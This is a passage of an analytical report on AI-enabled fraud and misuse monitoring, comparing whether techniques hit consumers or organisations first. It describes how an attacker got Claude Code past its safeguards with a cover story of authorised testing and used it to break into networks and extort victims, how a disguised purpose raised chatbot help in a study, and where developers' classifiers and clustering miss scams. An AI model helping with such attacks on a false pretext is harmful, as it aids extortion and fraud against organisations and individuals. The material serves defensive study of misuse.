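Forged credentials might also carry over to fraud against companies, which often involves a fake lawyer. Another group in the 2026 report, also probably in Cambodia, posed as at least six law firms that recover money for fraud victims. It used ChatGPT to make attorney registration records and a New York bar membership card, but OpenAI found it deceiving only individuals. Schneier's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* describes a later Cambodian network that ran dating, investment, gambling and fake police scams at once, also against individuals.

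### What chatbots would help with

Safeguards could affect who was hit first if chatbots helped with one kind of fraud and refused to help with another. The study by Mai and colleagues makes it possible to check this, because it tested the same 14 models on frauds against individuals and against companies. The researchers wrote prompts for three kinds of offender: an untrained individual, a technically skilled individual and an organised group. The user was open about the criminal purpose in half of the prompts and claimed an innocent one, such as preparing a talk on security, in the rest.

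This produced 20,088 evaluations, which another AI model graded from one to six on two scales. The first, actionability, measured whether a criminal could use the response directly. A refusal scored one, generic information two and ready-to-use material four, and the top grades were for software that could carry out the task itself. The second measured whether the response went beyond what a web search would find.

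On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored two or below and 5.6% scored four or above. Two of the models were versions with their safeguards removed, and 22.5% of their responses scored four or above. Disguising the purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points. Stock instructions meant to switch off a model's safeguards made almost no difference, and neither did the offender's level of skill.

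The models helped most with executive impersonation, followed by romance scams and then identity theft, but the help varied much more by model than by type of fraud. The safeguards therefore gave offenders no reason to target consumers first and were, if anything, slightly weaker against fraud on companies.

Chatbots may still have been useful to scammers despite the low scores. The prompts asked for help with planning and carrying out crimes, whereas the scammers in OpenAI's reports mostly wanted translations, which look harmless when each message is read alone. The study also left out voices and images, used only simple ways to bypass safeguards, and did not compare the models with people using a search engine.

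The percentages apply only to the models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. Mai and colleagues said fives and sixes were rare because the models could not yet carry out such tasks on their own. Models have improved a great deal since then, and in the summer of 2025 some criminals were already handing over whole stages of a crime to AI agents, which the study did not test.

### AI agents

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, for extortion. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

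The attacker first gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing. The agent then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, helped the attacker move through the victims' networks and sorted the stolen data. The attacker also used it to analyse victims' finances and work out how much to demand. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and the attacker threatened to publish the data if victims didn't pay.

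Anthropic mentions no earlier attacks on individuals by this person. The method also has no obvious consumer version, because most of the work is exploring a large network and deciding which of its contents are valuable. Individuals appear only as a later option. In one plan, Claude Code listed extorting the organisation, selling its data, blackmailing its major donors one by one, or combining these, and recommended starting with the organisation.

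Consumer scams would have given no warning of this attack, even to a hospital that had followed every one on dating apps and family phones in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's release of Claude Code in February 2025, about half a year before it published the case, was a better signal. So were systematic evaluations of the models, which had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

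State hackers had started even earlier. Anthropic's August report also describes a Chinese attacker who used Claude as an adviser and programmer during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets, apparently including telecoms companies and government databases. The campaign must have begun by about November 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. The group got into a few of them. Its operators chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but it made mistakes, such as inventing passwords.

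This way of working spread within a year. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, the company found it among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals working alone:

- One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.
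- A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms went after roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.
- A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that manages political campaigns.

The technique therefore spread from one kind of attacker to another, but organisations were the main targets throughout. A hospital would have learned most from attacks on other organisations, including foreign ministries and technology companies that otherwise had little in common with it.

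Some of these break-ins also harmed individuals. A ShinyHunters affiliate ran an online shop selling stolen payment cards, with a map of the cardholders' addresses. A Russian espionage group got into at least three companies that provide hotel wifi, to put malicious software on guests' devices. In cases like these, an attack on a company is an early warning for individuals such as bank customers and hotel guests.

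AI that holds conversations by itself has also reached consumers on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a studio in China was using Claude to play members of more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented members exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. Users bought in-app coins to keep talking. The studio also had recruits, roughly one for every three invented members, who handled the video calls that Claude could not.

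The dating apps came to light eight months after the extortion case, but they are a poor example of reverse migration. Anthropic compares them to a Telegram bot, described in its August 2025 report, that wrote messages for romance scammers and had over 10,000 monthly users. The apps seem to have grown out of earlier dating fraud, and there is no sign that anyone involved had learned from the hackers.

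People could have used hacking agents against consumers before organisations without this appearing in Anthropic's reports. The company sees only what people do with Claude, so it would have no record of someone using an open-weight model to break into home computers. It also says that it publishes the most notable and novel cases. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity, far more than it has described in detail.

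### Faked photos and receipts

Shops, employers and insurers often pay out based on a picture. 肖's *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (2026), published in China's Workers' Daily in August 2026, describes a man who bought durians and other expensive fruit online, used AI to make pictures of them rotting, and claimed refunds without returning anything. He then sold the fruit. He obtained more than 100 refunds on goods worth just over 16,000 yuan (a little over $2,000) before a court in Hunan province convicted him of fraud.

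The article also describes a clothing seller, Li Ran, who had agreed to refund a customer if the customer cut up the garment. The customer's photo showed suspiciously regular cuts, and the bow and pattern had disappeared. When Li pointed this out, the customer withdrew the claim but made it again the next day. Li refused, and the platform paid the refund anyway. She said refusing refunds can bring bad reviews and make a shop less visible. Wang Xinran, who sells porcelain, spotted a similar fake, and the buyer threatened her. She was so busy collecting evidence that she listed nothing new for days.

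In these frauds on consumer platforms, the consumer is the offender and a business loses the money, so under this report's definitions they hit organisations from the start. But a shop like Li's is a very weak organisation, with no fraud department and no final say over its own refunds.

The same trick can be used on private individuals. In August 2025 an Airbnb guest complained that a host had claimed more than £12,000 from her using photos of damage that appeared to have been altered. Such cases are probably less common, because few people pay strangers for damage without a company in between.

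The best-known figures on insurance claims come from Allianz, an insurer, and those on expense receipts come from AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses. These are different kinds of evidence because Allianz was describing claims it received, while AppZen was describing a problem its product is meant to solve.

| Fraud | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Cases of altered images, videos and documents rose 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23 | Insurer's own data |
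| Expense receipts | AI-made receipts were about 14% of fraudulent documents in September 2025, against none a year earlier | Vendor's claim |
| Refunds | One man made over 100 false claims | Court case reported in 2026 |

None of this shows how common AI-made images are. Allianz counted all uses of editing apps, many of which need no AI, and a 300% rise could mean an increase from 10 cases to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000. AppZen's 14% is a share of fraudulent documents only, so if one receipt in a thousand were fraudulent, about one in 7,000 would be AI-made. The rise in that share from zero may also partly reflect better detection. For refunds, TechRadar's *AI image tools*, an opinion column from August 2026, has a headline that mentions a "multi-billion-dollar abuse problem" in retail, but that appears to cover all retail abuse. Retailers' own counts of AI-made refund photos would be much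 more useful.

The order of the dates in the table, with insurers first, then employers, then shops, may not be the order in which they first met the problem. The refund case is dated by a court's decision, and shoppers were surely sending misleading photos long before that. Nothing links the people behind the three kinds of fraud, and a shopper, an employee and a policyholder can each think of altering a picture without learning it from the others.

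The release of new tools probably explains more. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much better image generator, and within days people were posting convincing fake restaurant receipts made with it. Expenses departments could have taken those posts as a warning without waiting for reports from online shops.

Shops' experience is still useful to insurers and employers, because it shows which checks fail. Wang Jialin, a lawyer quoted by 肖, points out that platforms often compress the pictures people upload, which can destroy information about where they came from. It is then much harder to prove that an image is AI-made than to make one. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor, suggests that platforms let software approve small, ordinary refunds and have a person review claims from frequent claimants, new accounts and large orders, comparing the photo with the seller's packing video and delivery records.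 An insurer can similarly send someone to look at the car, and an employer can check a receipt against the payment on the company card.

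## What do counts of AI fraud cases show about the order?

The histories of cloned voices, fake faces and chatbots rest on a few early cases, so one older case could reverse the order in any of them. A count of many cases depends less on any single one. *AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) analyses 167 documented cases of fraud involving AI or deepfakes from around the world between 2019 and 2025. Over those years, victims shifted from companies towards individuals, which runs against the early-warning idea. Companies also bore most of the losses at first, but individuals' share grew later.

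### What a shift towards individuals means

The number of cases rose sharply after 2022, when generative AI tools became available to the public. This fits the profit model, in which an expensive technique is first used against organisations and reaches consumers as it gets cheaper. The study uses Cyber-Routine Activities Theory, which holds that online crime happens when a motivated offender finds a suitable target without a capable guardian, such as a security team or a regulator. Cheap tools create more offenders and individuals have few guardians, so the theory can explain a shift from organisations to consumers. But it could equally explain the opposite shift, in which offenders start with unguarded individuals and move on to richer targets.

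The totals can also shift towards individuals even when consumer cases give early warning of a particular technique. Suppose one technique produces ten company cases from 2019 to 2022. A new technique then produces 20 consumer cases in 2023, and 40 consumer cases and 10 company cases in 2024. The companies' share of all cases falls from 100% to 0% and then recovers to 20%. Victims have shifted towards individuals overall, yet companies had a year's warning of the new technique. The study's result is therefore evidence against the claim that AI fraud as a whole started with consumers, and much weaker evidence about any one technique.

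Cases averaged 24 a year but rose sharply after 2022, so there must also be few from 2019 and 2020. If there were five, and four had company victims, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of cases with company victims would run from 28% to over 99%.

Loss totals can depend on even fewer cases. *Deepfake fraud caused financial losses nearing $900 million*, from the privacy software company Surfshark, combines data from the AI Incident Database and Resemble.AI on deepfakes covered by the media. It lists 64 incidents for 2017 to 2023, 150 for 2024 and 580 for the first half of 2025. Of the $897 million in total losses, individuals lost 60% and businesses 40%. But the businesses' $356 million appears to include $138.5 million in potential losses from attempts to get past identity checks in Indonesia. Without that estimate, the businesses' share would be 29%.

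The cloned-director fraud of January 2020 accounts for another $35 million, more than a quarter of all the losses Surfshark records for 2019 to 2023. But *Warning*, a paper on how well people recognise cloned speech, reports that the manager in that case transferred only $400,000 before he realised something was wrong. An analyst who used that figure would find far smaller company losses in the early years.

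A "case" can also be one phone call or an entire criminal business. Surfshark describes an investment scam, allegedly run from Tbilisi in Georgia, that took $35 million from more than 6,000 people. The total matches the cloned-director fraud, but the average loss was less than $6,000 per victim.

### Complaints to the FBI

Complaints to the police cover many victims who never appear in the news. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for 2025. Of these, 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses were related to AI.

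| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of all complaints of this type | Losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and family-distress scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
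| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | $0 | 0% |

Complaints about investment fraud were eleven times as likely to mention AI as complaints about business email compromise. Family-distress scams cost victims over $5 million, a sixth of what AI-related business email compromise cost. There were few of those business cases, but their average loss was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise in general. Offenders may save AI for bigger targets, or companies may investigate large losses more carefully and so discover the AI more often.

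These figures cannot show the order of events, because the FBI did not track AI before 2025. They cover a single year, so they cannot show growth either, and they put losses at $893 million. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), a paper comparing research on deepfakes with the harm they have done, is therefore wrong to credit the FBI with documenting rapid growth in this kind of fraud and losses "in the billions". If the bureau keeps the label, its figures for 2026 will be the first that allow a comparison. A rise in AI-related business email compromise in 2026 or 2027, after a rise in investment fraud, would at least fit the order expected of an early warning.

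Even then, the label would be a problem, because the FBI applies it to any complaint that contains a reference to AI. It would seem to cover someone who lost money to a fake company that promised to trade shares with AI, even if the scammers used none. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed" to be AI-assisted, which the label doesn't establish. The FBI thinks the number is too low. It notes that all investment fraud cost over $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, but the gap between the two figures would be just as wide if most of these scams used no AI.

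Companies probably notice the use of AI in fraud less often than consumers do. A person who invests after seeing a celebrity's face in an advert may later learn that the celebrity never made it. A company that receives a false invoice rarely gets such a clue that AI was involved. Companies can also report directly to the FBI's field offices, and the Internet Crime Complaint Center's ransomware figures leave those reports out. Some companies report an attack without stating a loss, which may be why the 16 AI-related ransomware complaints show a total loss of zero.

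The FBI's crime types do not separate consumers from organisations either. Its definition of business email compromise includes individuals who regularly make wire transfers. It defines employment fraud as a crime against a person who believes they have a real job, but its example of AI in this category is an applicant who targets an employer by using a fake voice in an interview. The listed types also add up to only 13,496 complaints, so about 40% of the complaints that mention AI have no published type.

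A count of all fraud can mislead when it is used as a count of AI fraud. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Fuels Record Number of Fraud Cases* covers the first half of 2025, using British data from Cifas, a fraud-prevention body. One of the steepest rises, of 647% to over 16,000 cases, came from a scam that doesn't require AI, in which scammers offered people good deals on mobile phones, sent the wrong handset and redirected the returned phones to their own addresses.

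### Before and after ChatGPT

Another approach avoids deciding which crimes involved AI. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tested whether reports of online abuse in general jumped when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the data before an event and measures how the data depart from it afterwards. Their equation was

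weekly reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × release + β₃ × time since release + error,

where "release" is 0 before ChatGPT came out and 1 afterwards. β₂ is therefore the sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in the weekly growth.

The researchers applied it to two databases. The first is AbuseIPDB, where server administrators and security systems report internet addresses when they see attacks or other malicious activity from them. The researchers collected 464 million of these reports from January 2022 to October 2023. The second is Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. They had 281,115 of these from January 2021 to October 2023.

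| Database | Jump in weekly reports | 95% confidence interval | Size of jump against the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseIPDB | 1.12 million | 625,000 to 1.61 million | About a quarter |
| Chainabuse | 722 | 416 to 1,028 | About three quarters |

After the jump, scam reports to Chainabuse grew by about ten more each week than before, while the trend at AbuseIPDB did not change significantly. Both jumps remained when Luu and Samuel used a different type of model, and the Chainabuse jump also remained when they allowed for the price of bitcoin.

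AbuseIPDB mostly reflects attacks on organisations' systems, and Chainabuse probably mostly reflects scams on individuals. The equation sets the same date for any change in both databases, so it cannot show which group was hit first, even if the results suggest that consumers were hit harder. A researcher could find out by estimating the date of the change separately for each database and comparing the two.

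It is also doubtful that ChatGPT caused the jumps. FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in the same month, which could easily have led people to report more scams. AbuseIPDB accepts automatic reports, so a few large contributors could raise its totals without any rise in attacks. Criminals would also have needed time to work out how to use a new chatbot, so a gradual rise would be stronger evidence of ChatGPT's influence than an immediate one.

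### What gets into an incident database

Incident databases may miss the first case of a technique, because a case has to get through several steps to be included. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases got through each of these six steps, one in 64 would reach the database.

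Mengesha and colleagues judge that a case is most likely to be counted if it is dramatic, clearly related to AI and harms an individual English-speaking consumer who complains loudly. This bias should make consumers appear to be hit first, so the 167-case study's finding that companies were hit first carries somewhat more weight. But the second step, establishing that AI was involved, favours company cases because companies can more often pay someone to do it.

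The two best-known databases collect incidents in different ways. The AI Incident Database, which had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, relies on submissions that human editors check. At that point, 123 named people had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had 9,218 incidents. It uses AI to sort news articles, and it can list one event several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

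The number of entries in an incident database can be much higher than the number of separate cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm in the US and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three cases were left.

The OECD's fraud entries have the same problem. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Target Majority of Organizations, Study Finds* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Bitdefender, in which 59% of organisations said they had faced AI-assisted deception in the past year. *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) combines the FBI's figure of $893 million with £1.28 billion of fraud in the UK and gambling fraud in Africa. Neither entry describes a specific incident with a date, so neither can help show when a technique came into use.

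The AI Incident Database's *Incident 834* covers several Chinese prosecutions, including "AI undressing" scams and fake relationships conducted in synthetic voices. Its editors note that they combined separate incidents because the news reports did. The 167-case study cites China as evidence that well-aimed regulation can reduce AI fraud, but if reports there often combine cases this way, a count of published cases would make fraud look rarer than it is.

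Mengesha and colleagues also tried to establish whether particular harms were becoming more or less common relative to people's exposure to them. They concluded that nobody could tell for deepfake scams or for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial organisations. The AI Incident Database had one matching cyberattack in the first year they examined and two in the second. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by comparing it with everyone criminals might have called, because the number of people actually called is unknown. Attackers do not disclose their attempts, and people rarely report the failed ones.

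A database entry can still prove that someone had used a technique by a certain date. The first use may have happened long before.

### How publicity creates an order

Suppose that criminals start using a technique on consumers and companies on the same day. Every month there are 100 consumer cases, of which 1% become public, and 5 company cases, of which 10% become public. If n is the number of cases a month and r is the share that becomes public, the average wait for the first public case is

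1 / (n × r) months.

That is one month for consumers and two months for companies. If cases become public at random, a consumer case will appear first two-thirds of the time. An analyst would then probably report a lead time of about a month even though there was none.

Publicity can also hide which group was hit first. If the companies in this example had been hit a month before the consumers, the consumers would still appear to have been hit first about 40% of the time.

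A change in publicity can create a shift like the one in the 167-case study. Suppose the monthly numbers stay at 100 and 5, but at first only 0.1% of consumer cases become public, because newspapers do not yet regard a faked call to a grandmother as news. One consumer case then becomes public every ten months, along with five company cases, so companies account for 83% of published cases. If newspapers become more interested and the consumer rate rises to 1%, the companies' share drops to 33%. Criminals would seem to have moved from companies to individuals, although their behaviour has not changed. Newspapers became much more interested in AI after 2022, which probably explains some of the shift in the study.

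Nobody knows the real rates, and they cannot be worked out from the published cases. A survey could help by asking random samples of people and firms whether they had received a call in a cloned voice, and in which month. The answers would not depend on which cases journalists report, but they would still depend on whether people can recognise a cloned voice.

### A fairer test

A researcher could test AI fraud in the same way as older crimes, by following a fixed list of FBI warnings and recording which techniques reach organisations. In 2025 the bureau published 37 public service announcements and 30 industry alerts. In a December announcement, it warned that criminals were altering photos to use as proof of life in fake kidnappings. A researcher could add that technique to the list now and record whether anyone later sends a company an altered photo of an employee. However, the FBI chooses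 its warnings from cases it knows about, so a list of newly released AI tools would be more neutral.

The researcher would then code each case by technique, so that a face swap counts the same in a romance scam as in a call to an accountant. Two people should code the cases independently, without seeing the dates, and record whether an investigator established that AI was involved or the victim only suspected it. The researcher would also have to exclude techniques that work only against consumers or only against organisations, such as beating a lender's identity check.

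For each remaining technique, the researcher records the gap between the first consumer case and the first organisational case. If only consumers have been hit so far, the researcher should record the gap as "at least" the time since the first consumer case. Measuring from the third case on each side instead of the first would guard against a single mistaken report, but it would worsen the effect of publicity. In the example with 100 and 5 cases a month, the chance that consumers appear to be first would rise from 67% to 79%.

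A sign test can then show whether consumers came first more often than chance would explain. It ignores the length of the gaps and counts only which group came first. If there were no tendency either way, each technique would be like the toss of a coin, and the probability that consumers come first in at least k of n techniques would be

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k techniques out of n. For 8 out of 12 this gives 794/4,096, or about 0.19, so a result at least that favourable to the early-warning idea would turn up by luck almost one time in five. For 10 out of 12 it gives 79/4,096, or about 0.02, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a real tendency.

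Treating the count like coin tosses assumes that consumer and company cases are equally likely to appear first when both groups are hit on the same day, but consumer cases get more publicity. If they would appear first two times out of three for that reason alone, the probability of consumers being first in at least 10 of 12 comparisons is about 0.18. Only 12 out of 12 would then be convincing, with a probability of about 0.008. If there were a hundred public consumer cases for every company case, even 12 out of 12 would not be convincing, because it would happen by chance 89% of the time.

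Twelve techniques are also too few to detect a moderate tendency. If consumers came first in 70% of techniques, a researcher with 12 fairly reported techniques would get 10 or more only about a quarter of the time, so a result below 10 would be only weak evidence against the idea. She would need about 40 techniques to have an 80% chance of detecting the tendency, and there may not yet be 40 that are distinct enough. Techniques that depend on the same tool are not independent. If the twelve came from only four tools, and everything made with one tool went the same way, the best possible result would be four out of four, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.06.

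Far too few AI cases have been collected to show whether misuse usually reaches consumers or organisations first. Organisations seem to have been first for cloned voices, hacking with AI agents and faked photos of damage, and consumers for automated conversation and blackmail with fake sexual images. Live face swaps and chatbot-written messages are too close to call. Consumers therefore seem to have been first in two of the other five types, and someone drew up the list after seeing the outcomes.

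## What can AI developers see early?

Published counts of fraud depend on a victim, a police force or a journalist noticing it. An AI developer may notice sooner, because a criminal who wants a chatbot to invent a lover or translate a script usually asks before contacting the victim. OpenAI has written of the "unique vantage point of AI companies", which see a different part of a crime from the part that email providers and social media sites see. But no case that OpenAI or Anthropic has described in detail clearly shows a group moving from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, and in the most relevant case OpenAI learned of the scammers from WhatsApp.

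### How a developer finds misuse

Developers automate part of their monitoring with classifiers, programs that label text as probably harmful or probably harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that check users' requests and the chatbot's answers, either before or after the user receives them. The developer can then block an answer or look more closely at the account.

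Fraud often gets past such checks because the requests look ordinary. OpenAI puts much of the misuse it finds in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or criminal, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. It therefore looks for patterns of behaviour as well as harmful requests.

Some of those patterns link accounts. In 2025 OpenAI found Korean-language accounts that were active in the same short periods, each with its own technical task. In another investigation, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Activity outside the chatbot can help too. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators traced text from ChatGPT to accounts on X, then noticed that those accounts and a second set had quoted the same post within a few hours.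 They also found images that an older operation had shared, but decided this was not enough to prove a connection.

Human investigators then have to work out who is behind the accounts. In one case this was easier because the scammers texted an OpenAI investigator, who then received their WhatsApp messages as a victim would. Other companies also provide leads. OpenAI used Anthropic's published account of one influence operation to link it to a group that OpenAI had banned the year before.

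After banning a group, developers often share indicators, such as web addresses and account names, with other companies and the authorities. The ban may not last long. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to its models, but the operator was back within days.

### The Poipet network

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a Cambodian network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a city that public reporting has often linked to scam compounds. Following a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI found a group of ChatGPT accounts used for four kinds of scam at once. Some scammers posed as romantic partners, and some of those introduced their victims to fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered false gambling bonuses, or posed as police officers and demanded fines for serious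 crimes.

The four scams shared many steps. The scammers invented people, translated messages and forged images of documents, including passports, legal notices and confirmations of share purchases. They told victims to make a deposit, pay an activation fee or settle a fine, and then to send a screenshot of the transfer. Judging by the scammers' own messages, they may have dealt with hundreds of people, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

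Some accounts also kept records of workers' debts, fines and pay deductions, or advertised jobs for "chatters" that came with flights and meals. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so the people typing the messages may have been victims themselves. If managers decide what such workers do, they could switch a compound from targeting lonely individuals to targeting accounts departments as soon as they thought it worthwhile.

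The scammers had presumably reached WhatsApp users before OpenAI began to investigate, so in this case a consumer platform warned the AI developer. OpenAI does not say when the accounts first worked on each scam, so outsiders cannot tell how long the network went unnoticed or which scam came first.

### Has any group been seen changing target?

OpenAI says that it "routinely" sees scammers switch between types of scam or combine several. That flexibility would make it easier for them to move from targeting individuals to targeting organisations. But OpenAI gives no figures, and all four Poipet scams targeted individuals. A gang that moves from romance scams to fake police calls needs a new story, but not the knowledge of payment rules that invoice fraud requires.

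Other published cases only partly fit the pattern of consumer abuse followed by attacks on organisations. OpenAI says the Cambodian group behind the fake law firms also impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's complaint centre, but only to deceive individuals. A separate group, probably Chinese, wrote to US officials and policy analysts and asked ChatGPT about face-swapping software, but OpenAI mentions no earlier consumer scams. The Russian-speaking criminal who turned from hotel-booking platforms to AI companies was targeting organisations in both cases. The ShinyHunters affiliate who sold stolen payment cards was also attacking companies, and Anthropic does not describe an earlier consumer stage.

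The lack of a published example is only weak evidence that such moves do not happen. Both companies choose which cases to publish, and they can lose track of people they ban. Suppose a developer bans a romance-scam network in March and the same people start impersonating executives in December. The developer will connect the two scams only if those people return to its chatbot and the developer recognises them.

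### Analysing conversations in aggregate

Classifiers and investigations of known groups may miss a technique nobody has thought to look for. A developer can look for such techniques by analysing a large sample of conversations together. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this.

Clio, the company's system, starts with raw conversations, a million of them in the main example. An AI model writes a short description of each one, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out names and other private details. Clio also records simple facts such as the number of messages. It converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the descriptions into clusters by assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre. A model reads samples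 from each cluster and writes a title and summary, and Clio arranges the thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings.

Analysts see a map of the clusters and their titles, but not the conversations. They can colour the map by each cluster's size, its growth rate or how often safety classifiers flagged its contents. A fast-growing cluster about urgent messages from relatives in trouble might be an early sign of a consumer scam. A similar cluster about executives some months later would be worth investigating.

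In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% under the right broad topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attempt to adapt a family-emergency script for use on a company, a sample of a million would contain about ten. Clio discards clusters that are too small, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of its privacy protections, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. An analyst would need a sample of about five million to expect 50 such attempts, which would cost roughly $2,440. Price is therefore not the main obstacle, but k-means, the algorithm Clio uses to group conversations, might still put those 50 into a larger cluster about ordinary business emails.

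For safety investigations, Anthropic uses a less private version that keeps small clusters and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see the results, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone because of a cluster. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Staff could find a scam centre in the same way.

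In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, then also ran Clio on a large sample of conversations. Repeating this analysis after every major release could reveal parallel adoption.

Clio can also reveal where classifiers fail. Anthropic compared how often its classifiers flagged each cluster with another model's ratings of how worrying the same conversations were. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. If they also missed translations of scam messages, they would have missed the task scammers seem to request most often. Anthropic has since described a method that summarises each conversation and then summarises the summaries, which helps staff spot harm spread over many innocent-looking requests.

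### People who ask whether a message is a scam

The targets of scams use chatbots too. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, which it estimated was up to three times as often as people used it to carry out scams. If people made two million checks a month, that ratio would imply at least about 670,000 uses for scams, though OpenAI does not explain what it counts as one use. For every scam operation in that report, OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for people who asked. OpenAI gave no newer figure when it reported on the Poipet network.

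When someone pastes a suspicious message into an AI assistant to ask about it, the developer receives a copy, even if the scammer wrote it by hand or with another company's model. Both private individuals and employees could ask such questions. A developer could count each week how many people asked about a faked relative and how many about a faked executive, then compare when each kind of question appeared without relying on which cases journalists had reported.

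The comparison would still be uneven. A phone call is harder to paste into a chatbot than a text message, so the count would probably miss many cloned voices. News stories about a scam prompt more people to ask about it, and people who believe a scam do not ask. Many employees use their company's chatbot account, and Tamkin and colleagues' published usage figures leave out business customers. A count with the same exclusion would miss many of the accountants whose questions matter most. Comparing growth in each type of question, instead of totals, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

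### Signs of a move towards organisations

Developers could look for several more specific signs that a consumer technique was reaching companies. Each has an explanation that does not involve migration.

| Sign | Example | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A group of accounts changes its pretext | Messages from a son in trouble give way to messages from a finance director | The accounts belong to a reseller with many customers |
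| A consumer script returns with job titles | "Don't tell Mum" becomes "don't tell the team" | Both scripts come from older frauds |
| Scammers start to research companies | A romance-scam account asks who approves payments at a firm | The scammers are doing their own office work |
| An identifying detail reappears | The email address behind a scam account sends a false invoice | Someone else bought the email account |
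| Employees ask about a known consumer scam | A payroll clerk asks about a fake police call to her office | News coverage has made people suspicious |

Resellers seriously weaken the first sign, a change in an account's target. Anthropic found one account passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. If one customer wrote romance scam messages in May and another wrote false invoices in June, the account would seem to have changed target although neither customer had. A user's research into companies is also ambiguous, because scammers can use AI for ordinary business tasks. One scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules, allocate desks and manage its accounts.

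To check whether a scam script has reappeared, a developer could remove the names and roles from scams it has already found and keep only the plot. "Your son has had an accident, a lawyer will ring, tell nobody" and "we are buying a company, a lawyer will ring, tell nobody" would then look alike. The developer could use the same embeddings as Clio to find such matches among millions of requests. A match alone would not establish that the script had moved from consumers to organisations.

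The developer would also have to record the groups that never changed target and those that moved from organisations to consumers. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, including spies, propagandists and scammers, but it has not published how many changed target.

### What developers miss

Open-weight models leave the largest gap in what developers can see. Once someone downloads one and runs it on their own computer, its developer receives no requests to check and has no account to ban. Anthropic banned a user who had Claude help build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system used local models, so the ban did not affect it.

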